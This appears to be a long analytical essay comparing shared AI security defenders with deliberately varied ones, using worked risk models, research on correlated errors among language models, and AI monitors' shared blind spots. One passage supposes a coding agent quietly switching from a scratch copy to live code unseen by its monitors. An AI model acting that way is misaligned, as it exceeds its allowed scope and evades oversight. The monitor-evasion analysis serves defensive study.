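They also reject the objections that monoculture gives applicants too little or too much control over their prospects. Their reply to the second objection comes closer to evasion than anything else in their paper. An applicant can "game" an algorithm by raising their score without becoming a better candidate, and a single algorithm gives everyone the same target. Hedden and Raghavan answer that applicants facing many algorithms may still pick one employer and game its algorithm. That seems right for someone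 who wants one job, but it is less reassuring about an attacker who wants to get into a thousand companies.

The objection Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously concerns information. Several independent algorithms together hold more information than any one of them, so sharing a single algorithm can waste information if it is only about as good as the others. A shared algorithm can also stop everyone from learning. In one of their models, people repeatedly choose between two options and see only the result of the option they pick. If the better option has an unlucky start, people who share all their information may drop it and never discover their mistake. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, one shared pool of information is more likely to lead to the wrong answer than several separate pools.

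This does carry over to security, since defenders usually investigate only what their model flags. Defenders who all use the same model therefore miss the same attacks. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a little randomness can often solve the learning problem. For example, a security team could investigate a random sample of the files its model cleared, but attacks are so rare that a small sample would probably contain none.

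Their main answer to the information objection is that a single supplier could combine many algorithms into an ensemble and give every employer the combined score. They simulated this with 1,000 applicants whose true quality followed a bell curve, adding random errors half as large as the typical spread in quality. Employers who shared the average of many independent estimates hired the best people, those with separate estimates did almost as well, and those who shared a single estimate did somewhat worse. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that such ensembles are always practical, since collecting every hiring manager's opinion could defeat the purpose of using an algorithm.

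Ensembles are easier to build in security, where a vendor can send the same file to several models and pay for the extra requests. But the simulation assumed that the estimates had independent errors, and Hedden and Raghavan say that real algorithms are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Averaging can also be the wrong rule when someone is trying to get past the ensemble. If one model gives a file a 100% chance of being malicious and four give it 0%, the average is only 20%, and the file may get through. A vendor could instead block any file that at least one model flags, but customers would then have to deal with every model's false alarms.

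## The case for shared models with deliberate variation

Birman and Schneider advised the Air Force to standardise first and diversify soon after, and the same approach could work for defenders who rely on AI. Everyone would use the strongest models, but vendors would make their customers' defences differ enough that an evasion built for one would often fail against another.

Defenders can introduce variation in three main ways. An ensemble runs several models on the same input. Randomization selects the model or its settings randomly for each request. Per-deployment variation gives each customer a version of the defence that stays different from other customers' versions. All three have predecessors in ordinary software, where researchers have spent almost thirty years learning which attacks variation can stop.

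### Three decades of varied software

Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997), in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, observed that computers are far more alike than they need to be. A programming language specifies what a program must do but leaves many details open, such as where in memory the program keeps its data. Manufacturers ship the same arrangement to everybody, so attackers can rely on it. Forrest and colleagues wanted to randomize these details, a change legitimate users wouldn't notice.

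To demonstrate the idea, they modified a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program. Their version added 8 to 64 bytes of random padding to the larger blocks of a program's working memory. This broke a known buffer overflow attack on a Linux printing program, because the attack depended on the exact distance between the buffer and the address it had to overwrite. The programs they timed ran about as fast as before and needed roughly 10–15% more working memory. But Forrest and colleagues acknowledged that diversity can't stop attacks that use a program as its code specifies. For example, rearranging memory won't protect a website that lets anyone reset anyone else's password.

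The most successful version of the idea is address-space randomization, which Windows Vista used to shuffle the locations of code and data in memory. According to *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, by Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, it first appeared in 2000 in PaX, a security add-on for Linux, and most major operating systems later adopted it. It works only while the attacker doesn't know the locations. On older machines, the code an attacker needed could be in only 65,536 places, and researchers broke into a web server by trying them one by one, in 216 seconds on average.

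Evans and colleagues argue that a moving target defence, which keeps changing the locations while the program runs, often helps much less than people expect. If the locations stay the same, an attacker can rule out each wrong guess and will need to try about half the possibilities on average. Changing the locations after every guess prevents this, but only doubles the expected number of guesses.

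Changing a secret key helps much more when the attacker has to learn it piece by piece. A four-byte key has more than four billion possible values, but an attacker who can test one byte at a time needs at most 1,024 guesses. If the key changes partway through, the attacker has to start over. In one model, changing the key every 50 or 100 guesses was ineffective, but changing it every 4 guesses made the attacker's chance of success about a million times lower than changing it every 100.

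In *N-Variant Systems*, Cox, Evans and colleagues used variation without relying on secrecy. They ran two variants of a web server with no valid memory addresses in common and gave both the same requests. An attack that relies on a particular address must fail in at least one of them. A monitor detects the difference and stops the attack before it can affect anything outside the server, even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works. Running two variants increased response time by 17.6% on a lightly loaded server and cut the traffic a busy one could handle by 48%, because the server had to do most of its computing twice.

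AI defenders can't yet get the same guarantee, since nobody knows how to build two models that provably have no evasion in common. Variation is also riskier in AI models, because changing a model's training or instructions changes how it classifies files, including harmless ones, whereas moving a program's data around in memory doesn't affect what the program does.

### Why a fixed model is an easy target

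*A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) applies the idea of a moving target to machine learning. It describes an attack that takes no skill. The attacker sends ordinary inputs until the model makes a mistake, then keeps sending the input that caused it. If the model errs on 2% of inputs, this takes about 50 tries. An attacker with 10,000 tries can then make the model wrong on the other 9,950, raising its error rate from 2% to 99.5%.

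Making the model more accurate doesn't help much. The model would have to err on only about one ordinary input in 10,000 to keep its error rate under this attack at 5%. Randomness with fixed odds doesn't solve the problem either, because the attacker can look for an input that fools the model more than half the time and repeat it.

Goodfellow therefore wanted models that keep changing after release. The paper's toy example is a model that stores every input and does not classify the same input twice. This would stop simple repetition, but the model would also fail to classify the second copy when two people innocently received the same email. An attacker with a private copy of the model could also prepare thousands of different evasions in advance. Goodfellow presented the paper as a research proposal, without experiments, and expected that changing models would need to be combined with other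 measures, such as limits on how many requests each user can make.

### Asking several models

A vendor can build an ensemble by sending each file to, say, three models from different developers and combining their verdicts. Suppose each model misses 10% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless files, and their mistakes are independent. If any one model can block a file, an attack gets through only when all three miss it, which has a probability of 0.1³, or 0.1%. But a harmless file is blocked when any of the three flags it, so the false alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%.

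The vendor could instead block a file only when at least two models flag it:

| Rule | Attacks missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 10% | 2% |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| At least two of three | 2.8% | 0.12% |

A majority vote catches more attacks than a single model and raises fewer false alarms. Letting any model block a file catches far more attacks, but it also raises more false alarms. A customer who receives 100,000 harmless files a day would get 2,000 false alarms with a single model, about 120 with a majority vote, and about 5,900 if any model could block a file.

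All the combined figures depend on the models making independent mistakes. Software reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini warn in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (2004) that mistakes are rarely if ever independent. In experiments where separate teams wrote versions of the same program, the versions often failed together, though using several was still much more reliable on average than using one. If 2% of attacks fool all three AI models for some shared reason, the any-one rule misses at least 2% of attacks, twenty times the figure in the table. If the models also tend to flag the same harmless files, that rule causes fewer false alarms than the table shows.

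Littlewood and Strigini also show why the two best detectors may not make the best pair. Suppose half of all attacks are phishing emails and half are malicious scripts. A vendor already uses a model that misses 5% of the emails and 15% of the scripts. The vendor can add one of two other models. The first has the same miss rates as the current model, an average of 10%. The second misses 20% of the emails but only 4% of the scripts, an average of 12%.

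If the models' mistakes are independent within each type of attack, adding the more accurate model leaves 1.25% of attacks undetected, while adding the less accurate one leaves 0.8%. The difference is larger against an attacker who sends only the type most likely to get through, since 2.25% of scripts get past the pair with the more accurate model, while at most 1% of either type gets past the other pair. Vendors therefore need to know how well models do on each type of attack, which an overall accuracy score doesn't show.

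Running three similarly priced models costs about three times as much as running one. The vendor can run them all at once, but has to wait for the slowest before clearing a file under the any-one rule. It also has to retest the combination whenever a developer updates one of the models. Auditing is fairly easy, since the vendor can save each model's verdict.

An ensemble also doesn't make evasions harder to reuse. If every hospital uses the same three models with the same rule, an attack that gets past all three at one hospital will probably work at the others.

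### Choosing by chance

Suppose a vendor has ten configurations of its product, with different models, prompts or checks, and picks one at random for each request. An evasion that works on three of the ten has a 30% chance of succeeding on the first try. An attacker who gets five unnoticed tries has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, because the chance of failing all five times is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

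This assumes that the vendor makes a fresh, independent choice each time and that nobody reacts to the failures. If the defenders notice half of the failed attempts and shut the attacker out after each one they notice, the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is only about 46%, even with unlimited attempts. If they notice every failure, it stays at 30%. Randomization therefore works much better when somebody investigates failed attacks. The investigation has to be quick, because an attacker can send the same attachment to five employees at once and get five tries before anyone has read the first alert.

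A vendor can also combine randomization with an ensemble. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) describes a system for detecting prompts written to manipulate an AI model. The system has a collection of detectors, each trained on a different dataset, and runs a random subset of them on each prompt. It uses a subset mainly because running every detector takes more computation as the collection grows.

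A defence becomes predictable when a vendor uses its best configuration nearly every time. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) studied this problem in power grids, where attackers may feed operators false sensor readings. A generative model proposed many possible changes to the defence. As attackers observed more of the system, choosing at random among the workable changes kept detection rates substantially higher than always choosing the top-rated one.

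The number of configurations can also overstate the protection. Sengupta and Chowdhary (2026), in *ε-Indistinguishability in Moving Target Defense*, built a cloud service with 27 combinations of web server, Python version and database, then measured how long each took to respond. An attacker who could detect differences of 1.9 milliseconds could narrow the possibilities to nine, and a more precise attacker could narrow them to three. AI models probably differ more than this in speed, and also in the wording of their answers. Identifying the configuration doesn't help an attacker much if every request gets a new random one. But if the vendor keeps each configuration for an hour, attackers can wait for one that their evasion works against.

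Randomization adds little computation and almost no delay, since each file still needs only one request. Testing takes more work because each configuration has to be good enough to protect a customer by itself. If some are worse than the best one, customers get worse protection against ordinary attacks. The vendor also has to record which configuration it used each time so that investigators can find out why the product let a file through. Customers may also be annoyed when the product blocks a file one day and accepts it the next.

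### Giving each customer a different defence

A vendor could instead give a thousand hospitals the same foundation model but adapt it to each one. It could fine-tune the model (train it further) on different examples for each hospital. It could also vary the instructions, so that one hospital's model first checks where a file came from and another's first checks what the file does. Each hospital could add private rules, such as blocking any unapproved program that tries to open patient records. The model could also use local data, such as the fact that a hospital's scanners never connect to the internet.

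Suppose an attacker develops an evasion that works at one hospital and would also work at 30% of the others. Variation doesn't make the first hospital any safer, but it means that an attack on all thousand hospitals succeeds at about 300. If each hospital's version always gives the same verdict on the same input, repeating the evasion doesn't help. If verdicts were randomized instead, so that each try had a 30% chance of working, five unnoticed tries at each hospital would get the attacker into about 830. The hospitals that block the attack can also warn the rest.

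The average is 300 successful break-ins whether or not the versions' gaps are independent, but a much worse outcome is more likely if they aren't. With independent gaps, the number of break-ins will usually be between about 270 and 330. If the versions are so similar that an evasion works on either all of them or none, there is a 30% chance of a break-in at every hospital at once.

Variation also has to be fairly strong to discourage attackers. A million-dollar evasion costs $1,000 per victim if it works at a thousand hospitals and about $3,300 if it works at 300, which may still be a good investment. If it works at only 50, the cost rises to $20,000 per victim.

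Changing the prompt might not remove a shared blind spot, because a foundation model that never learned to recognise some trick may well miss it under any set of instructions. Evans and colleagues call an attack that avoids whatever the defence varies a circumvention attack, and conclude that changing the variation more often doesn't help against it. Private rules and local data seem more promising, because an attacker can't learn them by studying a copy of the model. An attacker also has more time to study a version that stays the same, so the vendor may need to change it occasionally. A later section covers experiments to test how much variation is enough against an attacker who adapts.

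Varying instructions and rules is cheaper than training separate models. *MorphStrata* (2026), which studies forecasting models, notes that keeping several randomised versions adds substantially to training costs. It reduces these costs by adding random noise to selected parts of one trained model to create each version. The defence tended to work better when the versions differed more from each other, so a vendor that saved money by making versions that barely differ would probably get weaker protection.

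Using different versions slows down the vendor's fixes, though not individual requests, because the vendor has to check that each fix works on all thousand versions. The vendor could compromise by dividing the hospitals into 20 groups of 50 and giving each group one version, but then an evasion that works at one hospital would work at the other 49 in its group.

Investigating mistakes also becomes harder. When an ordinary program crashes, it can send its developers a report with the memory location of the problem, which they match to a line of code. If every copy has a different layout, they can't do this without a map of that particular copy. *SoK* (2014), a survey of automated software diversity, listed error reporting and patching as unresolved problems. *∆Breakpad* (Abrath, Coppens and colleagues, 2017) presented a crash reporting system that adapts the debugging information to each version.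 AI vendors would have a similar problem whenever a hospital asked why its version missed an attack.

### Whether AI agents can make variation affordable

People have said before that large-scale variation was about to become practical. Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz (2014) thought it already had, because cloud computing could produce individual versions of a program and the internet could deliver them. Twelve years later, Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026), in *Rising From the Ashes*, still count software diversity and moving target defences among the good security ideas that are not in wide use. They argue that AI agents could change this, and list four obstacles:

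1. Defences have to change faster than attackers can adapt, often within seconds, and people can't reconfigure systems that quickly.
2. The work requires expertise in areas such as compilers and network design, which few people have.
3. A scheme designed for one system rarely works on another, because each has its own software, speed requirements and other constraints.
4. Designers have to balance security against speed, compatibility and ease of checking, and nobody has a practical general method for deciding what to vary and how often.

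An agent could study a system, write variants of its software and schedule the changes. Ciocarlie and colleagues point out that once such an agent is built and checked, it can run on many systems at little extra cost. They also think agents could write each system's security settings, which are often so complicated that administrators turn the protection off. Agents could also remove code that a particular customer doesn't need. On a typical Linux desktop, programs use on average only about 5% of the standard C library, a collection of common functions. Trimmed programs would give attackers less code to exploit, and customers with different needs would end up with different software without anyone adding variation for its own sake.

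This argument is plausible, but *Rising From the Ashes* doesn't test it. Agents seem most likely to help with the shortage of experts and the work of adapting a scheme to each system, since both mostly require skilled labour. They could deal with the problem of speed by preparing variants in advance. Deciding what to vary is harder, because a wrong choice may look fine until an attacker finds the gap that all the variants share. The examples also concern ordinary software, and checking that two versions of a program give the same output is easier than checking that two versions of an AI defender are equally good at spotting new attacks.

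Ciocarlie and colleagues warn that agents can behave unpredictably, that people will have to verify their work, and that an agent with privileged access can become a security risk itself. Copying one agent to thousands of systems could also create a new monoculture. If the agent makes the same mistake in every variant, or an intruder takes control of it, the variants won't protect anyone.

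## A worked model of when sharing one defender helps and when it hurts

Using different models costs money and sometimes lowers quality, while sharing one model risks all defenders failing at once. A simple example helps compare these drawbacks and shows which facts would change which option is better. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured the real ones for AI defenders.

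Suppose 10,000 organisations each use one AI model to stop attacks, and the best model has a 2% chance of missing a given attack. If a model misses the attack, the attacker breaks into every organisation that uses it; otherwise they are all safe. In reality, two products built on the same model may give different answers, which would make the outcomes less extreme.

### Five models of equal quality

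If all 10,000 organisations share the best model, the expected number of breaches per attack is 2% of 10,000, or 200. This is an average over many attacks. About 98 in 100 attacks breach no organisations, and the other two breach all 10,000.

Suppose instead that there are five equally good models, each with 2,000 users, that make mistakes independently. The expected number of breaches is still 200, or 40 per model. The chance that at least one group of 2,000 is breached is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, but the chance that all five are breached is 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion. Mass breaches are therefore more frequent than with one shared model, but usually much smaller.

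A collapse here means that one attack gets into more than half of the organisations. With five models, this requires at least three to miss the same attack, which has a probability of about 0.008%. Over 50 independent attacks, the chance of at least one collapse is about 64% with a single shared model and 0.4% with five.

### When the other models are worse

The five models probably won't be equally good. Suppose the best one still misses 2% of attacks but the other four each miss 6%. The expected number of breaches rises to 520, with 40 among the best model's users and 480 among everyone else. The chance of a collapse is about 0.12%, compared with 2% if everyone shares the best model.

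Mixing therefore adds 320 expected breaches per attack and makes a collapse much less likely. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much worse it is for organisations to fail together than to fail separately. Let H be the extra harm of a collapse, on top of the harm from the breaches themselves, measured in single breaches. Mixing pays if:

H > 320 / (0.02 − 0.0012) ≈ 17,000

In other words, 10,000 simultaneous breaches would have to be about as bad as 27,000 separate ones. That seems possible for hospitals, which rely on each other to take patients in an emergency, but much less likely for online shops that lose their customer lists.

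The threshold depends heavily on the quality of the other four models:

| Attacks the other four models miss | Expected breaches | Chance of a collapse | Extra harm at which mixing breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 0.008% | None |
| 3% | 280 | 0.02% | 4,000 breaches |
| 6% | 520 | 0.12% | 17,000 breaches |
| 10% | 840 | 0.47% | 42,000 breaches |

If the other four miss more than about 17% of attacks, mixing is worse on both counts, because three of the weak models will fail together more often than the best model fails alone. Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion about ordinary software in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*. In their simulations, diversity didn't necessarily make a whole network safer, mainly because its effect depended so much on how vulnerable the different versions were.

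Mixing also helps less if one model stays dominant. Suppose the best model has 60% of the users and the other four have 10% each. The best model's failure is then enough to cause a collapse by itself. The chance of a collapse is back to 2%, although it would usually involve 6,000 organisations rather than all 10,000.

*Software diversity* (Neti, Somayaji and Locasto, 2012) borrows a family of formulas from ecology that can measure this kind of imbalance. One of them divides 1 by the sum of the squared market shares, which gives the equivalent number of equally popular products. Five equal shares give 5, but one share of 60% and four of 10% give 2.5. The 2011 market shares used in the paper for desktop operating systems were 91%, 6% and 3%, which give about 1.2.

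### Why failing together could be worse

A collapse could do extra harm partly because there aren't enough people to repair everything at once. *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management* presents a model in which shared software raises the expected loss, because many computers fail together and take longer to repair. The paper contrasts this with investing, where diversification leaves the expected loss unchanged and so appeals only to people who dislike risk.

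Suppose repair teams in the example can restore 200 organisations a day. If an attack takes down one group of 2,000, its members wait five days on average, for a total of 10,000 days of downtime. If it takes down all 10,000 organisations, the average wait is 25 days and the total is 250,000 days. Total downtime therefore rises 25-fold when the number of victims rises fivefold.

Averaged over all attacks, sharing the best model causes 5,000 days of downtime per attack. Mixing it with four worse models that each miss 6% of attacks causes about 3,100 days, even though it allows 520 breaches instead of 200. Mixing causes less downtime until the other models miss more than about 9% of attacks.

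But a breach can also do harm that doesn't depend on how many other hospitals are waiting for repairs, such as exposing medical records. If this harm is equivalent to more than about six days of downtime per breach, sharing the best model is better again. So the case for mixing models is stronger for attacks that shut down services than for attacks that steal data.

### When the attacker can choose

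So far, attacks have arrived at the same rate whatever the defenders do, but real attackers can decide whether an evasion is worth developing. Suppose an evasion costs $1 million to find and earns $150 from each victim. If all 10,000 organisations share a model, it brings in $1.5 million, a profit of $500,000. If it works on only one of five equally popular models, it brings in $300,000, a loss of $700,000.

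This could reverse the earlier result. An attacker who only wants money would develop the evasion against the shared model and break into all 10,000 organisations, but would not develop one against any of the five separate models. The 2% miss rate no longer matters much, because the attacker is paying to find an attack that the model misses.

An evasion built against one model may also work on others. If it works on each of the other four with probability t, the expected return is:

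$0.3 million × (1 + 4t)

When t is above about 0.58, the attack is worthwhile again, so the five models no longer deter the attacker, even though they are different products from different companies. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* instead counts the fewest distinct attacks needed to break a set share of a group of models.

An uneven market makes the attack easier to justify. If the most popular model has 60% of the users, an evasion against it earns $0.9 million before any transfer and becomes profitable once t exceeds about 0.17.

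Weaker models can also undermine deterrence. Suppose finding an evasion costs a third as much against a model that misses 6% of attacks as it does against the best model. The attacker then spends about $333,000 to earn $300,000, and a transfer probability of only 3% is enough to make the attack profitable. Organisations that switch to a much worse model to add diversity may therefore attract attacks that the best model would have deterred.

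### Attackers whom diversity doesn't deter

With no transfer, an attacker needs to earn $100 per victim to break even against a single shared model and $500 per victim to break even against one of five. Using five models therefore deters only attackers who earn between $100 and $500 per victim. Those who earn less wouldn't profit from either attack, and those who earn more can afford a separate evasion for each model and may eventually break into everyone anyway. Transfer narrows this range. If t is 0.3, the upper limit falls to about $227.

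This seriously limits the economic argument for diversity. A criminal who hopes to extort thousands of dollars from each victim would still find the smaller groups worth attacking. However, needing five evasions would slow the criminal down and give defenders time to react after the first.

Nagaraj and Lee argue that cost matters even less to a government planning sabotage. In their simulation, an attacker seeking profit preferred the shared model over a smaller target once 36 agents depended on it, while one seeking disruption preferred it once five did. These numbers are illustrative too, but they show how much the effect of sharing a defender depends on the attacker's goal.

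Deterred attackers may also switch methods. In another part of Nagaraj and Lee's model, an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a method that defenders can detect and one that they can't. As defenders spend more on detection, the attacker moves nearly all the effort to the undetectable method. This assumes that total effort stays fixed, but some real attackers would presumably give up. Still, a hospital may be vulnerable to an attacker with a stolen password even when evading its defender is no longer worthwhile.

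The hardest part to estimate is how quickly the danger grows as more organisations adopt the same AI model. In a 2012 model by Neti and colleagues, both the benefits of common software and the risk of attack grow with the number of users, but the researchers didn't know the shape of either curve. They suggested collecting data from hacking contests in which each team could choose between two alternatives for every service, such as two email servers or two databases, and could see what the other teams had chosen. A similar contest with AI defenders would be a cheap way to find out whether attackers concentrate on the most popular model, although people competing for points may behave differently from criminals.

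### How many monitors a group is really worth

The five models in the example made independent mistakes. Now suppose the mistakes are correlated. A company averages the risk scores that N AI monitors give each file. Each score has an error with variance s², a measure of how widely the errors spread, and the errors of any two monitors have correlation r. When r is 0, one monitor's error doesn't help predict another's, and when r is 1, the errors always move together.

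When the company adds up the scores, the monitors' own errors contribute N × s² to the variance of the total. There are also N(N − 1) ordered pairs of different monitors, and each contributes r × s². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

s² × [r + (1 − r)/N]

As the company adds monitors, the second term shrinks but the first doesn't, so the variance never falls below r × s².

The same formula gives the effective number of monitors, which is the number of independent monitors whose average would be equally accurate:

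N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Five monitors with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.8 independent ones. At 0.5 they are equivalent to 1.7, and at 0.8 to only 1.2. Adding monitors can never raise this number above 1/r, where r is the correlation, so a company whose monitors have a correlation of 0.5 can't get the equivalent of more than two independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula from survey statistics to nine AI models that judged how pairs of sentences were related. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. The formula works best when every pair of models has roughly the same correlation. Kohli checked the result with a second method that doesn't require this and got almost the same answer.

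Correlations vary between tasks and models, from 0.21 among the ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) to 0.77 among the three forecasters in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026). The next section covers the evidence from security.

### The defensive monoculture result

Nagaraj and Lee apply the same variance formula to what they call the "defensive monoculture". If a company's AI monitors share a foundation model, they argue, the monitors' errors will be correlated along a shared blind direction, a kind of change that they all detect poorly. Adding more copies can't reduce the error in that direction below r × s². Reducing it further requires monitors that observe the system in different ways.

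The mathematics is simple and correct, but the result needs several assumptions:

- All the monitors take noisy readings of the same underlying state, and the company averages them.
- The errors have the same variance and the same correlation between every pair, as they would if each combined a part that all the monitors share with an independent part of its own.
- The shared foundation model causes the correlation. Nagaraj and Lee assume this and don't estimate r for any real model.

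Their simulation matched the formula to within 0.004, which confirms the algebra but says little about real monitors.

In this worked model, monitors can still detect an attack in the blind direction because they take new readings over time, but extra copies won't make them much faster. The assumption that new readings help is probably too optimistic for AI models. A model with a true blind spot may make the same mistake each time it sees the same file, in which case more readings would help as little as more copies.

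Nagaraj and Lee treat attacks that leave no trace in any monitor's readings as a separate problem. For example, a company might have several monitors that count how often a coding agent deletes or overwrites things, but none that records what is being changed. If the agent switches from a scratch copy to the live code and keeps working at the same rate, adding more of these monitors would not reveal the switch, but adding one that records what is being changed would.

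### What the effective number leaves out

The effective number is easy to misuse. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula directly compares raw error variances only when all the judges' errors have the same variance. The formula also describes an average of several scores, whereas a security team usually cares most about the rare attack that everything misses.

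For two models that each miss 2% of attacks, with a correlation of r between their misses, the chance that both miss is:

0.02² + r × 0.02 × 0.98

If two defenders each miss 2% of attacks and their misses are uncorrelated, the chance that both miss an attack is 0.04%. With a correlation of 0.2, it is 0.43%, almost eleven times as high. The effective number of defenders falls only from 2 to about 1.7, which makes the loss of protection look minor. A correlation could therefore matter a great deal for stopping attacks even if it hardly matters for grading essays.

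Shared errors also make mixing less attractive in the original example. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an attack fools all five models for the same reason, while the best model still misses 2% in total and the other four still miss 6%. The expected number of breaches stays at 520, but the chance of a collapse rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Using the worse models adds as many expected breaches as before but gives only about half the protection against a collapse. Mixing is therefore worthwhile only if the extra harm of a collapse exceeds that of about 34,000 breaches, twice the earlier threshold.

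Deliberate variation can be worthwhile even when it removes much less of the shared error, if it barely lowers quality. Suppose a vendor makes five versions of the best model, and each misses 2.2% of attacks, including 1.5% that all five miss. The expected number of breaches rises from 200 to 220, and the chance of a collapse falls from 2% to 1.5%. The variation is worthwhile if the extra harm of a collapse is equivalent to more than about 4,000 breaches. Five different models would need a much larger benefit to justify 320 more breaches.

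### Where the three views differ

Supporters of all three views could accept this arithmetic and still disagree, because they would put different numbers into it. Five quantities matter most:

1. **The quality gap.** Supporters of uniform protection expect the best model to be much better than the alternatives, especially for organisations that can't tune several models well. Critics of monoculture expect the gap to be small enough that the alternatives are worth using. Supporters of deliberate variation want to avoid most of the gap by giving everyone a version of the best model.
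2. **Shared errors.** Mixing models from different companies works well only if they miss different attacks. Even some critics of monoculture, such as Ghanem, doubt that they differ enough. Deliberate variation faces a harder version of the problem, since all the versions may come from one model.
3. **Transfer.** Two models can make different mistakes on ordinary attacks and still fall for the same carefully designed evasion. The case for variation depends on keeping transfer low even when the attacker knows about the variation and plans for it.
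4. **The cost of finding an evasion.** What matters is this cost relative to what the attacker gains from each victim. If a good evasion costs $50 million, sharing a model may be safe from most criminals. If it costs $10,000, attackers can afford one for every model on the market, and mixing does little to deter them.
5. **The extra harm of simultaneous failure.** Critics of monoculture tend to think about hospitals, banks and power grids failing on the same day, when nobody has the capacity to help. Supporters of uniform protection think more about the everyday break-ins that a better model would prevent, where the harm to each victim is mostly separate.

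## Whether different models miss the same things

A second AI model helps a defender only if it catches some of what the first one misses. On exam questions and forecasts, models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. But when researchers ask them to search the same code for flaws, the models produce surprisingly different lists. No attacker had provoked the mistakes in any of these tests.

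### Shared mistakes on exams and forecasts

In the largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues collected the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, the average was 60%, compared with the third expected from random guesses, since each question has three wrong answers. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random guesses.

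Models from different companies still often made the same mistakes. On Hugging Face, when two models both got a question wrong, the rate at which they gave the same answer was 6.6 percentage points higher if they came from the same developer and 7.6 points higher if they had the same base architecture. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. Kim and colleagues estimated that two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same answer on about 60% of the questions both got wrong, and that this rose to about 74% when each model was one standard deviation more accurate. A hospital that buys the two best models may therefore get two whose errors are among the most similar. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced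 any connection between them.

These figures are of limited use for security because they measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong on the same question. Defenders care about the second number because the only wrong answer about a malicious file is that it is safe, so two models that both miss it always agree.

An older measure called error consistency deals with this. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, and both miss the same 4%. They are then both right on 84% of attacks and both wrong on 4%, so their results match on 88%. If their misses were independent, the results would match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Error consistency divides the extra matches by the most there could be:

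(0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A score of 0 means the detectors fail independently, and 1 means they always fail together. When both have the same miss rate, as here, the score equals the correlation between their misses.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended this measure to questions with several possible answers. Theirs, called CAPA, takes account of how confident each model is and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It has three steps:

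1. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, and add up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement.
2. Work out how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree, either on the right answer or, by luck, on the same wrong one.
3. Subtract the second number from the first, and divide by 1 minus the second number.

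For example, two independent models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions would agree about 65% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3). If two models with that accuracy agree 75% of the time, their CAPA score is about 0.28.

Using this measure, Goel and colleagues found that popular models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. This matches the effect of accuracy in the leaderboard data and is the best evidence that blind spots could converge as models improve. But some of the trend may come from errors in the exams. When an answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked as making the same mistake, and such questions make up a larger share of a model's apparent mistakes as it improves.

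Forecasting errors overlap even more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* describes a test in which GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, averaging 0.77, so by the effective-number formula the three were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. All three tended to put the chance of "yes" too high. The models might have seen some of the outcomes in training, but removing the 27% of questions suspected of this left the average correlation at 0.78.

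That probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, so an event that nobody expected pushes everyone's error in the same direction. Two people who independently answered "about 30%" to every question would have almost perfectly correlated errors. Older research cited in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* puts the typical correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, but those forecasters were answering different questions.

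### When one model checks another

Shared mistakes also make models worse at reviewing each other's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy, because a grader that would have made the same mistake marks it as correct. One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on the multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern.

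This gives some support to Ghanem's warning about using one family of models to write code and then test it. It also suggests using a tester from another company isn't enough, since the graders favoured similar models from other companies too. But marking exam answers is very different from reviewing code, where the tester can run the program and see what happens.

### Different lists from the same code

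Echo's study of three AI models suggests instead that different models miss different things. According to the company's own announcement, published by IT Business Net as *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), Echo gave Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 the same three open-source projects and the same software for hunting flaws. The models first produced 446 findings, of which all three had flagged only eight. Echo then removed repeats, false alarms, documented behaviour and problems that an attacker couldn't reach. Of the 121 issues left, one had been found by all three models, 20 by two and 100 by only one.

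GLM-5.3, the cheapest model, found validated issues that Mythos had missed. It cost about $22 to run, compared with $303 for Mythos.

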